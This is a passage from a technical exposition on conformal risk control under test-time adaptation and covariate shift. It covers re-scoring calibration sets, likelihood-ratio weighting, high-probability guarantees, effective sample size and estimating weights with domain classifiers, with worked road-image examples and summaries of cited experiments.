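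Using equal class shares would restore the coverage guarantee, but with the simplest score, it achieved less than a fifth of the reduction in set size that came from using shares based on the labels. The operator could also take the shares from a separate labelled sample, or estimate them from the pooled inputs with a method that ignores which images are new. An exact method would add each candidate label to the count and rerun Conf-OT each time. At 1.1 seconds per run, this would take about 18 minutes for each ImageNet image, unless each run could reuse computation from the previous one.

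Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025), in *Trustworthy Few-Shot Transfer of Medical VLMs through Split Conformal Prediction*, also use calibration shares in SCA-T, which learns new class descriptions by lowering entropy on the pooled images. LATA's default version uses no labels in the adaptation. It works much like LAME, but on calibration and test images together. The comparison by Bozorgtabar and colleagues, with 16 calibration images per class on average, suggests that joint treatment matters:

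| Method | Coverage (90% target) | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 89.0% | 4.0 |
| SCA-T | 89.8% | 3.3 |
| LATA, no labels | 90.0% | 3.1 |
| LATA, calibration class shares | 91.0% | 3.2 |
| TransCLIP | 72.6% | 2.2 |

TransCLIP, a clustering method designed for accuracy, improved accuracy here by 4.6 points but lost coverage. The Conf-OT paper suggests this may be because TransCLIP lets neighbouring images influence each other without optimising the calibration and test sets jointly. LATA also uses neighbours but kept its coverage, which fits that explanation.

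### Adapting afresh from each input

An operator who wants to adapt to one image at a time can reset the model to the same starting weights after each image. The adapted score for image x and candidate label y then depends only on x, y and those weights, so adaptation and prediction together form one fixed score function. If the method makes random choices, such as crops, it must draw them independently and from the same distribution for every image.

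The calibration images must go through the same procedure. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the operator would also adapt separately to each calibration image. The true label would score 0.05 in 60% of cases and 0.95 in the rest, so λ would be 0.95 and every set would again contain both labels. Coverage would return to 100%, and adaptation would neither help nor harm in this case.

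Methods such as LAME adapt to a batch instead. They fit the same design if the operator forms calibration batches in the same way as test batches and treats each batch as one example, with its share of misses as the loss. This is expensive in calibration data. With 1,000 images in 20 batches of 50, the CRC condition for α = 0.1 is

(20/21) · R̂(λ) + 1/21 ≤ 0.1,

so the empirical miss rate can be at most 5.5%, compared with 9.9% if the images counted separately.

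Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reasoning Calibration*, use adaptation with a reset to decide when a language model can stop reasoning. Their method, ORCA, trains a small probe that reads the model's internal state after each step and estimates whether its current answer is right. For each prompt, ORCA proceeds as follows:

1. Start the probe from the same initial weights.
2. After each reasoning step, compute the probe's confidence in the current answer.
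3. If the confidence reaches a chosen level, stop and return the answer.
4. Otherwise, treat the answer as wrong, take a gradient step that lowers the probe's confidence in similar states, and continue.

The probe changes throughout the reasoning, so calibrating the initial probe would be useless. Zhou and colleagues instead run the complete procedure, updates included, on 1,000 held-out calibration problems. They try stopping levels from the most cautious downwards, using a binomial test at each to rule out a risk above the limit. They stop at the first level that fails and use the last one that passed. With a 10% limit and 90% confidence, a level passes if at most 87 of the 1,000 problems end in an error. This guarantees, with high probability, that the risk on new problems from the same distribution stays within the limit.

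At a 10% limit, ORCA saved up to 47.5% of the computation on such problems with Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model. On MATH-500, a separate set of math problems, it saved 67.0%, compared with 24.8% for a probe that did not adapt, and the error rate remained low. The theorem does not cover the MATH-500 result, because those problems were not part of the calibration data. Without true answers, Zhou and colleagues calibrated on whether the early answer matched the one the model would have reached with its full budget. The guarantee then applies only to agreement with the full-budget answer, which may be wrong.

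Kotte shows why a good result on one new dataset is weak reassurance. When thresholds for language-model outputs were calibrated on one dataset and applied to another, risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. In those cases the model's average risk on the new data was already above the limit, so the system would have had to decline many more questions to stay within it.

### Adapting as images arrive

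Resetting discards everything the model learned from earlier images, but the operator can keep it when the examples in the stream are independent. Before batch t arrives, the map A depends only on batches 1 to t − 1. The operator re-scores the calibration set through A, chooses λ, and predicts the labels in batch t before the model adapts on that batch. The earlier batches are separate data from batch t, so the proof for a frozen map applies at every step.

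The distribution may drift from one batch to the next, but the weights for covariate shift would then have to change too. If each step is valid, the expected share of misses over the whole stream is at most α. This is again an average over calibration sets, and because every step uses the same calibration examples, an unlucky set can cause too many misses for months.

Updating on batch t before predicting its labels lets the new images influence the map. The update must then use the calibration inputs too, and treat them the same way as the new images, as in pooled adaptation. The prediction sets also must not guide later updates, because their sizes depend on λ, which depends on the calibration labels. The Conformal Uncertainty Indicator gives images with small sets more influence on the next update, so the calibration labels affect the next map. The effect is probably small, but the exact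 argument no longer holds.

### What the operator has to keep

Many test-time adaptation methods assume that the source data are no longer available, perhaps because patients' scans cannot leave the hospital. However, three of the four designs need calibration data again after deployment.

| When the model adapts | When to re-score the calibration set | Does the high-probability guarantee carry over? |
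|---|---|---|
| Once, on separate images | Once, after adapting | Yes |
| On calibration and test inputs together | With every test batch | No, but a guarantee for the batch exists |
| Afresh on each input | Never, after the initial calibration | Yes |
| After each batch in a stream | After every update | Yes, at any one step fixed in advance |

When the map changes, the new scores cannot be computed from the stored ones. If the weights change, the operator needs the calibration images. With 1,000 of these and batches of 50, the network must process 21 images for every one it has to classify. Output-space adaptation takes far less computation. A temperature change or prior correction needs only the labels and the original class probabilities, which for 20 classes means 20,000 probabilities. Methods that compare images also need their features.

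### Limiting harm on ordinary images

The operator may have a more modest concern, that an update meant for night images will worsen predictions on day images. The operator already has labeled day images and can use them to limit this harm without any labels from the night.

*RALC* (Yin, 2026) fits adaptation into calibration for segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a road scene. It uses an original model and an updated one, both fixed in advance. RALC adopts some of the updated model's label changes and keeps the original labels elsewhere. It favours changes where the updated model is much more confident in its label than the original model was in its label. A larger λ means fewer adopted changes. The loss on a normal image is the net increase in wrong pixels, or zero if the errors do not increase.

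This loss can rise with λ, because dropping a change that corrected an error makes the result worse. RALC therefore uses the largest loss at any threshold from λ upwards, written Lᵢ(λ) for calibration image i. Ordinary CRC would then require

L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ≤ (n + 1)α,

where B is the worst possible loss. In the main experiment, an image had 921,600 pixels and α was about 9,694. With B equal to the whole image, this condition would fail for every λ unless there were at least 95 calibration images.

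RALC replaces B with the number of pixels it would change on the new image. Each change can add at most one error, so this count is a valid bound, and computing it doesn't require the new image's labels. With ten calibration images and no losses on any of them, the rule may change up to 106,634 pixels, or 11.6% of the image. An all-or-nothing rule would have to reject the whole update whenever the two models disagreed on more pixels than that.

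The threshold now depends on the new image, which seems to break the symmetry. The proof therefore compares RALC's threshold with λ*, the symmetric threshold from the CRC proof, which is the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 true losses is at most α. The pixel count is at least the new image's true loss, so any λ that satisfies RALC's condition also keeps that average at most α. RALC's threshold is therefore at least λ*, and its expected loss is at most α.

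Yin tested the method on three models with updates trained on rain, snow, fog and night scenes. Each calibration used ten normal daytime images. The gains below were measured on 500 images taken at night or in bad weather. They are in percentage points of mean intersection over union, a measure of overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Model | Entire update on every image | All-or-nothing rule | RALC | Share of error budget RALC used on normal images |
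|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B2 | +8.9 | +1.2 | +4.4 | 15% |
| SegFormer-B0 | +5.9 | +0.5 | +3.2 | 28% |
| Mask2Former | +2.7 | +0.2 | +2.1 | 16% |

Part of RALC's lead came from accepting more errors on normal images. When Yin compared the two rules at the same measured loss, RALC still led by 1.1 to 2.4 points. With 250 calibration images, both rules adopted all three updates in full, so the method is mainly useful when labels are scarce.

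The theorem bounds only the expected number of added errors on normal images. It does not bound errors in rain or at night, and the gains in the table are experimental results. On rainy images from another dataset, RALC improved Mask2Former by 0.04 points, and applying the entire update made the model worse.

Even on normal images, the guarantee permits harm that might matter to a user, because corrections can offset new errors. With SegFormer-B2, RALC changed an average of 10,935 correct pixels per image to wrong ones. The overlap for riders on bicycles and motorcycles fell from 35.5% to 21.3%, although riders appeared in only 16 of the test images. The bound also holds only on average over calibration sets. In a test with 250 calibration images and a tighter budget, the mean loss was 85% of the budget, but 24% of random splits exceeded it.

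Other methods decide case by case whether to keep an adaptation, but no theorem supports the decision. In *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied heart scans from a different manufacturer's scanners. Adaptation left the average overlap with the true outline unchanged, but made the result worse for 58.7% of the 230 patients. Their router adapts for one step and measures how much of the outline has changed. It then undoes the adaptation, limits it or lets it continue, using cut-offs chosen on separate labelled scans.

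The router reduced the share of patients with worse results to 20.0%. But it did so by undoing the adaptation for 130 patients, and undoing it for 130 patients chosen at random would have reduced the share to about 26%. With the router, average overlap was 0.849, the same as with no adaptation. On prostate scans, one step of adaptation for every patient raised the overlap from 0.738 to 0.752, but with the router it was only 0.739, so nearly all of that gain was lost. Wang and colleagues also found that none of the signals they tested could predict which patients' overall overlap would fall.

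CRC could give such a router a guarantee. Let the loss be 1 if adaptation makes a patient's result worse and 0 otherwise, and let a larger λ undo more adaptations. Undoing an adaptation always brings its loss to zero, so the loss never rises with λ, and CRC can limit the expected share of patients harmed. That limit would hold for new patients exchangeable with those whose labelled scans were used to choose λ. If those scans came from the old scanner, the limit would not be guaranteed for patients scanned on the new one.

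## Weighted risk control when the covariate shift is known

Re-scoring the calibration images through an adapted model keeps the guarantee valid on the old road. To get a guarantee for the new road, the operator can give more weight to the calibration images that are more common there. Under covariate shift, this correction is exact if the operator knows the likelihood ratio w(x), which is how much more probable an input x is under the target distribution than under the source.

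### From source losses to target risk

In the road example, day images make up 80% of the source and 20% of the target, so each has a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Night images go from 20% to 80%, so each has a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. These weights equal the full likelihood ratio only if day images have the same distribution on both roads and night images do too.

Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability of input x under the source and the target, and r(x, λ) for the expected loss on x at threshold λ. Under covariate shift, r is the same on both roads, because an input's label probabilities do not change. Therefore

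target risk = Σₓ q(x) · r(x, λ) = Σₓ p(x) · w(x) · r(x, λ).

The last expression is the source average of the loss multiplied by w(x). At the old threshold, the sets miss 5% of day images and 30% of night images, which gives

0.8 × 0.25 × 5% + 0.2 × 4 × 30% = 1% + 24% = 25%.

This is the miss rate found earlier for the new road, but the calculation uses only labels from the old one.

### The weighted rule

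In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos and colleagues build this identity into the choice of threshold. For a new input x, the rule takes the smallest λ for which

(Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · Lᵢ(λ) + w(x) · B) / (Σᵢ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α,

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration example i and every loss lies between 0 and B. If no λ qualifies, the rule uses the largest one. When all the weights are 1, this is ordinary conformal risk control (CRC).

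The proof is the same as for ordinary CRC, but with weighted averages instead of plain ones. Let λ* now be the smallest threshold at which the weighted average of all n + 1 true losses is at most α. As in the earlier argument for adapted scores, each example is the new one with probability proportional to its weight, so the new example's expected loss at λ* equals that weighted average. The rule's threshold is again at least λ*, so the expected loss is still at most α.

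Weighted conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The condition then becomes

(total weight of calibration examples with scores ≤ λ) ≥ (1 − α) · (Σᵢ w(xᵢ) + w(x)).

The operator sorts the calibration scores and adds up their weights until the sum reaches 1 − α of the total, which includes the new image's weight. According to *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in 2019.

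Suppose the calibration set has 800 day images and 200 night images, with a total weight of 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 4 = 1,000. For a new night image the total is 1,004, so the weights of the missed images may add up to at most 100.4. The new image takes up 4 of this, which leaves 96.4 for the calibration images. The old threshold misses 40 day images and 60 night images, with a combined weight of 250, so it is far too low. A higher threshold that misses 16 day images and 23 night images has a combined weight of 96 and therefore qualifies. If those rates also held for new images, the miss rate on the new road would be

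0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 11.5% = 9.6%.

The same threshold would miss only 3.9% of images on the old road.

The threshold can differ between new images. A day image has a weight of only 0.25, which leaves 99.8 for the calibration images and may allow a slightly lower threshold. Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the result, so the operator could use 1 and 16 instead.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version with one threshold for all new images. It applies ordinary CRC to the weighted losses w(xᵢ) · Lᵢ(λ), with W · B as their upper bound, where W is the largest possible weight. In the example, this leaves 96.1 for the total weighted loss on the calibration images, so little changes. Unlike the version that divides by the total weight, this one needs a finite W and weights on the right scale.

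### What happens when an assumption fails

The derivation uses the same r(x, λ) for both roads, so it fails if the label probabilities change. Suppose the authority on the new road classes some heavy vans as lorries, and these vans travel mostly at night. If this raises the night miss rate at the weighted threshold from 11.5% to 20%, the overall rate is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 20% = 16.4%. The weights and the calibration losses do not change, so the operator gets no warning.

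The source must also contain every kind of input that occurs in the target. If 10% of the new images show snow and the old road never had any, the ratio for those images has a zero denominator. Weighting can still limit the miss rate to 10% on the other images, but if the sets miss every snowy one, the overall rate can reach 0.9 × 10% + 10% = 19%. An operator who can recognise snow should return every label for those images. As w(x) grows without limit, the left side of the weighted rule's condition approaches B, so the rule also returns every label.

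If the weights are wrong, the guarantee applies to a different distribution of images from the one on the new road. Suppose the operator believes that half of the new images come from the night, when the true share is 80%. The weights would be 0.625 for day and 2.5 for night, and a threshold that misses 3% of day images and 16.5% of night images would qualify. The actual miss rate would be 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 16.5% = 13.8%. Even a correct count of day and night images gives the wrong weights if nights on the new road are rainier. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* stresses that correct coverage requires an accurate likelihood ratio. In practice, the operator usually has to estimate this ratio from unlabelled images.

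The last step of the proof relies on the remaining assumption, that the loss never rises with λ. The rule's threshold is at least λ*, and without this assumption a higher threshold could have a higher loss.

### A thousand images worth about three hundred

Weighting makes the result depend heavily on the night images. They are a fifth of the calibration set but carry four fifths of its weight. The effective sample size measures the cost:

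(Σᵢ w(xᵢ))² / Σᵢ w(xᵢ)² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 3,250 ≈ 308.

The 1,000 weighted images are about as informative as 308 labelled images from the new road. If every image had a 10% chance of a miss, the standard error of the weighted miss rate would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for 1,000 equally weighted images.

A smaller shift reduces the effective sample size much less. On a road with 65% day images, the weights would be 0.81 and 1.75, and the effective sample size would be about 877.

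The average guarantee holds at any effective sample size, but the miss rate varies more from one calibration set to another when that size is small.

### When one image's weight forces a full set

Even if the sets miss no calibration image at all, the weighted rule still has to satisfy

w(x) · B / (Σᵢ w(xᵢ) + w(x)) ≤ α.

For B = 1 and α = 0.1, if the new image's weight exceeds one ninth of the total calibration weight, the prediction set contains every label, however confident the classifier is.

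In the day and night example, this would require a weight above 111, so a calibration set of 1,000 images is easily large enough. With only 30 images, 24 by day and 6 by night, the total weight is 30 and a new night image contributes 4/34, or 11.8%. Every night image would then get the full set of labels, while day images could still get smaller sets.

Rare conditions can cause the same problem in a large calibration set. Suppose fog appears in 0.1% of images on the old road and 12% on the new one. Each foggy image then has a weight of 120, and every other image has a weight of 0.88. A calibration set with one foggy image among 1,000 has a total weight of 1,000. A new foggy image adds 120, which is 10.7% of the new total of 1,120, so its prediction set must contain every label. With two foggy calibration images, the set can be smaller only if the threshold covers both and misses at most four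 of the other 998 images.

Full sets preserve the guarantee because they always contain the true label, but they give the user no information about 12% of the traffic. The rule is appropriately conservative here, because one labelled example provides very little evidence of how the classifier performs in fog.

### Guarantees for most calibration sets

The weighted rule controls risk on average over calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) simulated 1,000 calibration sets for each of several shifts. With ordinary weighted thresholds, the miss rate exceeded its target for about half of the calibration sets. A high-probability guarantee therefore needs a stricter method.

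Park, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, convert the source sample into a smaller target sample. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name in learning theory for high-probability guarantees.) Their method has three steps:

1. Keep each calibration example with probability w(xᵢ)/W, where W is the largest possible weight.
2. Treat the examples that remain as independent labelled draws from the target.
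3. Choose λ with the exact binomial calculation used when there is no shift.

In the road example, W is 4. The method keeps all 200 night images and one in sixteen day images, or about 50. The resulting sample has the new road's mix of 20% day and 80% night. With 250 images, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the prediction sets may miss at most 18 images, or 7.2%.

This is simple and exact, but it discards three quarters of the labels. The result also depends on random draws, so two operators with the same data can get different thresholds.

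*High Probability Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Almeida, Bravo and colleagues, 2025) uses every calibration example rather than discarding some. The source average of the weighted loss equals the target risk, so the method can test for each λ whether this average exceeds α. As Pournaderi describes the procedure, it tests thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stops at the first one that fails. However, the weighted loss can be as large as W · B, and a wide range makes the test less powerful.

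Pournaderi instead keeps the ordinary weighted threshold and sets a stricter risk level, α − γ. The proof uses only one concentration inequality. If the chosen threshold misses more than α of the target distribution, it must lie below a particular fixed score. This can happen only if the weighted calibration sample contains far too many scores below that value, and the inequality bounds the probability of that. For the 1,000 road images, Pournaderi's formula gives γ = 0.043.

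| Method, for 1,000 road images and α = 0.1 | Guarantee | Highest miss rate allowed in calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted CRC, for a night image | Average | 9.6% |
| Park and colleagues | High-probability, δ = 0.1 | 7.2% of the images kept |
| Pournaderi | High-probability, δ = 0.1 | 5.7%, weighted |
| Almeida and colleagues, with an empirical Bernstein test | High-probability, δ = 0.1 | About 4%, weighted |

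(Almeida and colleagues prefer a different test, which Pournaderi did not evaluate.)

Discarding data works best here because most of the new road's images have the largest weight. The ranking of the methods can change when large weights are rare. In one of Pournaderi's examples, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the source and about 1% of the target. Its members have a weight of 21, and everyone else has a weight of 0.99. Park and colleagues' method would keep only one example in 21, even though the shift affects just 1% of the target.

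Pournaderi's bound depends mainly on the average weight in the fraction α of the target with the largest weights. For α = 0.05 this average is 5.2, far below the maximum of 21. With 20,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.05, the bound allows a weighted miss rate of 4.1%, while the method of Park and colleagues keeps about 950 examples and allows 3.8%.

The operator can also cap the weights. In the same example, a cap of 1 removes the subgroup's extra weight and introduces an error of at most one percentage point, which the operator can allow for by aiming for 4% instead of 5%. The operator has to choose the cap from the weights alone, before anyone looks at the calibration labels.

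None of these methods can avoid the loss of information that effective sample size measures. Pournaderi proves that for any way of choosing a common threshold, there is some distribution of scores for which the miss rate differs from α by at least

(1 / (4√2)) · √(α(1 − α)/n_eff)

with probability of at least 1/4. Here n_eff is the number of calibration examples divided by the source average of w², which is 308 for the road. The resulting minimum is only 0.3 points, but it shrinks no faster than the square root of the effective sample size grows. The corresponding bound in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* also depends on the sum of the squared weights.

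Park and colleagues tested their method on DomainNet, which has images in 345 classes and six styles. They calibrated on 50,000 images from all six styles and tested on one style at a time, with a 10% limit on misses and δ = 0.00001. They had to estimate the weights, so they used a cautious version of the method that allows for errors in them. They also calibrated without weights at the level α/W, which is valid because the target miss rate is at most W times the source miss rate. Each cell gives the average miss rate and set size.

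| Target style | No correction | Level α/W | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 7.9% / 9 | 3.2% / 48 | 6.8% / 12 |
| Sketches | 14.2% / 13 | 2.0% / 142 | 7.8% / 40 |
| Infographics | 36.3% / 36 | 0.0% / 345 | 7.8% / 216 |

The weights brought the miss rate for infographics below the limit, but the sets contained nearly two thirds of all labels. The classifier's top prediction was wrong for 71% of infographics, compared with 37% of sketches.

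### Losses that can rise with λ

If the adapted map is fixed, the loss still satisfies the condition, because a higher threshold can only add labels and so can never turn a covered label into a miss. The condition can fail when λ controls the adaptation itself. Suppose λ sets how strongly similar images influence each other in LAME. As λ rises, the label for a blurred frame might change from "lorry" to "van" and then back to "lorry" as more distant images start to dominate. The decisions are then not nested, so the loss can rise as well as fall.

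The fix described earlier, which replaces each loss with its largest value at any setting from λ upwards, also works with the weighted rule. However, if one setting has a high loss, every lower setting is then assigned a loss at least as high.

*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* leaves the losses alone and restricts λ to a list of G settings. With enough calibration data, the average loss is close to the true risk at all G settings at once, so choosing among them adds only a limited error. For independent examples with known weights of at most W, the paper applies CRC to the weighted losses and bounds the amount by which the risk can exceed α:

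D = W · B · (√(log(2G) / (2n)) + 1 / (2√(2n · log(2G)))).

This assumes that the last setting is certain to qualify, for example because it returns every label. Otherwise the bound needs an extra term and a safety margin at that setting.

The factor W makes the correction expensive. For 100 settings and the road's maximum weight of 4, D is:

| Calibration images | Possible excess risk, no shift | Possible excess risk, W = 4 |
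|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.6 points | 22.5 points |
| 10,000 | 1.8 points | 7.1 points |
| 100,000 | 0.6 points | 2.3 points |

To guarantee a risk of at most 10% with 10,000 images, the operator would have to run the rule at a level of 2.9%. With 1,000 images, no positive level would give this guarantee. Reducing the list from 100 settings to five lowers the excess only to 5.2 points with 10,000 images, because D grows slowly with G.

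An experiment without any shift suggests that lowering the target by D can still be better than modifying the losses. The task was detecting objects in photographs, and the loss combined missed objects with a penalty for too many detections. The experiment used a risk limit of 33%, 2,500 calibration images and 200 settings. Ordinary CRC exceeded the limit in 48% of random splits. Replacing each loss with its largest later value reduced this to 2%, but raised the average number of detections from 5.1 to 12.6. Lowering the target by D reduced it to 1%, with 8.7 detections on average. The theorem did not cover this last result, because the final setting had a risk of about 32%, which was above the lowered target of about 29%.

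The tests of Almeida and colleagues could also be used, because they check each setting separately and do not require the loss to fall as λ rises. They give a high-probability guarantee, but the wide range of the weighted losses is a drawback.

### Adaptation changes only the size of the sets

An operator can apply the weighted rule to the re-scored calibration set under any of the valid adaptation designs described earlier. The weights stay the same because they depend on how common each input is, not on the model's output.

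In the earlier example of helpful adaptation, recalibration on the old road gave miss rates of 9% by day and 14% by night. The results on the new road would be:

| | Without weights | With correct weights |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25% | At most 10%, on average |
| Adapted model | 13% | At most 10%, on average |

Without weights, the adapted model comes closer to the 10% limit than the original model, but both exceed it. Weighting brings both within the limit, and adaptation can still make the prediction sets smaller. To reach 10% overall, the original model's night miss rate has to fall from 30% to about 12%, which may take many extra labels per image. The adapted model's night miss rate starts at 14%, so it may need fewer extra labels.

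If the adaptation goes wrong, the guarantee still holds, but the prediction sets grow. *Generalization and Informativeness of Weighted Conformal Risk Control Under Covariate Shift* (Zecchin, Hellström and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents the weighted rule as a way to guarantee risk control even with an unreliable predictor. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score "the single most important decision" in conformal prediction, because a poor score can make the sets uninformative even when coverage is correct.

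Park and colleagues tested the combination on ImageNet photographs that an attacker had subtly altered to fool the network. Adapting the network with unlabelled altered photographs reduced its error rate on them from 99.97% to 28.05%. Without weights, the adapted network's prediction sets missed 9.0% of the labels, which happened to be within the 10% limit. On artificially corrupted photographs, a network adapted in the same way produced sets that missed 12.7%. The cautious weights reduced the miss rates to 4.9% and 6.1%, but the average set grew from 5.5 to 13.9 labels on the altered photographs and from 9.3 to 35.8 on the corrupted ones.

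An altered photograph may never occur in the source, in which case the raw images have no finite likelihood ratio. Park and colleagues therefore relied on adaptation to give source and target images similar internal features, and estimated the weights from those features. This also requires covariate shift to hold for the features, meaning that images with the same features have the same label probabilities in both datasets. Adaptation without labels could break this assumption by matching the features of source vans to those of target lorries, and the weights would still look reasonable.

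## Estimating the shift from unlabelled inputs

The weights for day and night images came from counting two groups, but the new road may also have more glare, more rain and a different camera angle, in proportions nobody has recorded. The operator then has to estimate the likelihood ratio w(x) from unlabelled images from each road, and loses the exact guarantee of the weighted rule.

### A classifier that tells the roads apart

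The usual method is to train a domain classifier, which guesses whether an image comes from the old road or the new one. Write c(x) for its estimate of the probability that image x comes from the new road. If it learned from n_s source images and n_t target images, the likelihood ratio is

w(x) = (n_s / n_t) · c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

In a sample of 1,000 images from each road, the old road has 800 day images and 200 night images, and the new road has 200 day images and 800 night images. Of the 1,000 night images, 80% come from the new road, so a good domain classifier returns c = 0.8 for a night image, which gives a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. For a day image it returns c = 0.2, which gives a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. These are the same weights as before, obtained without anyone having to define day and night.

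The formula needs accurate probabilities, not just correct guesses. Small errors in probabilities near 1 have large effects on the weight. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49, and 0.99 gives 99.

High-dimensional inputs make such errors likely because they contain many details that can separate the two collections. If the new camera has a small smudge on its lens, a flexible domain classifier can recognise every new image from the smudge alone. It then returns a probability near 0 for almost every calibration image, and which of them get larger weights depends on noise. If 999 calibration images have a weight of 0.001 and one has a weight of 9, that one image accounts for 90% of the total weight. For raw images, the near-zero probabilities are correct, because no old image has the smudge and the two distributions do not overlap. A less flexible classifier avoids the extremes, but it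 may also miss the real shift and give weights close to 1.

Weighted conformal prediction can return infinitely wide intervals even when there are only a few input variables. In the simulations of *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, which used four variables, it did so more than half of the time. On measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five variables, it did so more than 90% of the time. The simulated shift was moderate, so errors in the weights are the likely cause.

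### The shortcut through model outputs

An image has thousands of dimensions, but the vehicle classifier returns only 20 probabilities, so one could train the domain classifier on these outputs instead. This also works with a black-box model, and the smudge affects the result only if it changes the predictions.

As with weights estimated from internal features, the label must have the same distribution given the output on both roads, which covariate shift on the images does not ensure. For example, take all the images for which the classifier gives its top label a probability of 0.9. That label is wrong for 4% of those taken in dry weather and 34% of those taken in the rain. If 80% of these images are dry on the old road and 20% on the new one, the error rates are

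0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 34% = 10% on the old road, and

0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 34% = 28% on the new one.

The distribution of labels given the images has not changed, but a domain classifier that uses only the outputs must give all these images the same weight, so the error rate on the weighted calibration set is still 10%. The condition would hold if the model's probabilities were exactly right for every image, in which case the operator would have little need for calibration.

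Even when the condition holds, the domain classifier can fail. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* tested this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in ten classes. The experiment created the shift by favouring test pictures with high entropy, so the true ratio depended only on the model's output. The target was a miss rate of at most 10% in 95% of trials. With a logistic domain classifier that used the ten class probabilities as inputs, the miss rate exceeded 10% in 28.0% of trials. Adding the entropy, the top probability and the gap between the top two as inputs reduced this to 6.5%, about the same as with the true ratio (7.0%).

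The three extra quantities added no new information, since all of them can be computed from the ten probabilities. But a logistic classifier cannot compute entropy from them, so when entropy was not included as an input, the weights came out too close to 1. The effective sample size stayed at about 80% of the full calibration set, which looks acceptable, and an operator watching for extreme weights would not have noticed the problem.

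### What a weight error costs

The same work proves a bound that separates the possible sources of excess risk. The method behind it chooses a threshold by repeatedly multiplying each calibration example's weight by a random number. It picks the smallest λ that keeps the weighted risk at or below α in, say, 95% of these draws. This accounts for luck in the calibration set, but it takes the estimated weights as given. The bound adds the cost of errors in them. For losses between 0 and B, with probability at least 1 − δ,

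target risk ≤ α + B · (Δ_w · Δ_s + Δ_shift + η).

- Δ_w is the weight error, the source average of the absolute difference between estimated and true weights.
- Δ_s measures how much the score's behaviour depends on the input. It is half the largest difference in expected loss between any two inputs at the same threshold, as a fraction of B.
- Δ_shift measures conditional shift and is zero under covariate shift.
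- η is the sampling error of the calibration set.

The weight error and Δ_s multiply because errors in the weights do harm only to the extent that they overweight inputs with lower losses. The estimated and true weights both average 1 over the source, so their differences average zero and would cancel if every input had the same expected loss.

The earlier example of wrong weights shows this in numbers. The operator used 0.625 and 2.5 instead of 0.25 and 4, so the weight error is

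0.8 × 0.375 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.6.

The chosen threshold missed 3% of day images and 16.5% of night images. Half the difference is 6.75 points, and 0.6 × 6.75 = 4.05 points. The operator expected a miss rate of 9.75% and got 13.8%, which is exactly 4.05 points more. In this case the product is the actual error. (The bound uses the largest difference at any threshold, so its own figure could be higher.)

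An operator without target labels cannot evaluate the whole bound:

| Term | What the operator can learn without target labels |
|---|---|
| Sampling error, η | Computable from the weights and the size of the calibration set |
| Dependence on the input, Δ_s | Partly visible in the source labels, for example by comparing groups of images |
| Weight error, Δ_w | Unknown; a very small effective sample size is a warning, but a large one proves nothing |
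| Conditional shift, Δ_shift | Nothing |

The experiments show how well the method can work with good weights. The table gives the share of trials in which the true miss rate exceeded 10%. The goal for this share was 5%.

| Data | High-probability rule without weights | Weighted CRC | Weighted Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression, 200 calibration examples | 85.2% | 42.8% | 5.0% |
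| Wealth from satellite images, unseen countries | 26.4% | 18.7% | 1.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with entropy among the inputs | 100% | 45.0% | 6.5% |

Weighted CRC limits only the average risk, so its high figures do not violate its guarantee. The satellite result covers only data splits that passed a check for overlap between countries, so it is little evidence about countries unlike any in the source.

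Adding calibration data does not correct the bias caused by leaving out the weights. In a simulated task with several labels per example, the unweighted high-probability rule exceeded its risk limit in 5.7% of trials with 10 calibration examples and in every trial with 250. The small sample required a wide safety margin, which happened to offset the bias in most trials, but adding data narrowed the margin without reducing the bias.

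### Adaptation can make weight errors cheaper

The bound gives a new reason to adapt the model. Suppose adaptation makes night images nearly as easy as day images, so that the threshold chosen with the same wrong weights misses 9% by day and 10.5% by night. The operator again expects 9.75%. The true rate is

0.2 × 9% + 0.8 × 10.5% = 10.2%,

so the weight error of 0.6 now costs 0.45 points instead of 4.05.

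This effect depends on a given score meaning much the same thing for every input, which greater accuracy does not guarantee. In the simulated regression above, the input x was a number between 0 and 4, and the label y was random noise around zero with standard deviation x. The method used |y| as the score, so noisier inputs had far more misses. With |y|/x as the score, every input would have the same miss rate at any given threshold, so the threshold calibrated on the source would be right for every covariate shift without any weights.

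Nobody knows the noise level of a road image this precisely, but the operator can check for progress in this direction. After adaptation, they can compare miss rates at the new threshold between day and night calibration images, or between images with high and low entropy. If an update reduces the average error but widens these gaps, the guarantee depends more on the weights than before. Entropy minimisation can do this because it may make the model confident on both easy and hard images. The comparison covers only groups that appear in the source data and that the operator thought to examine.

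### Two estimates that correct each other

Another method estimates target coverage from source labels without using the ratio. It trains a coverage model m(λ, x) on labelled source images to predict the probability that the true label of image x scores at or below λ, then averages the model's predictions over unlabelled target images. Under covariate shift, the estimate is right if m is right, but a wrong m can distort it as badly as wrong weights distort a weighted estimate.

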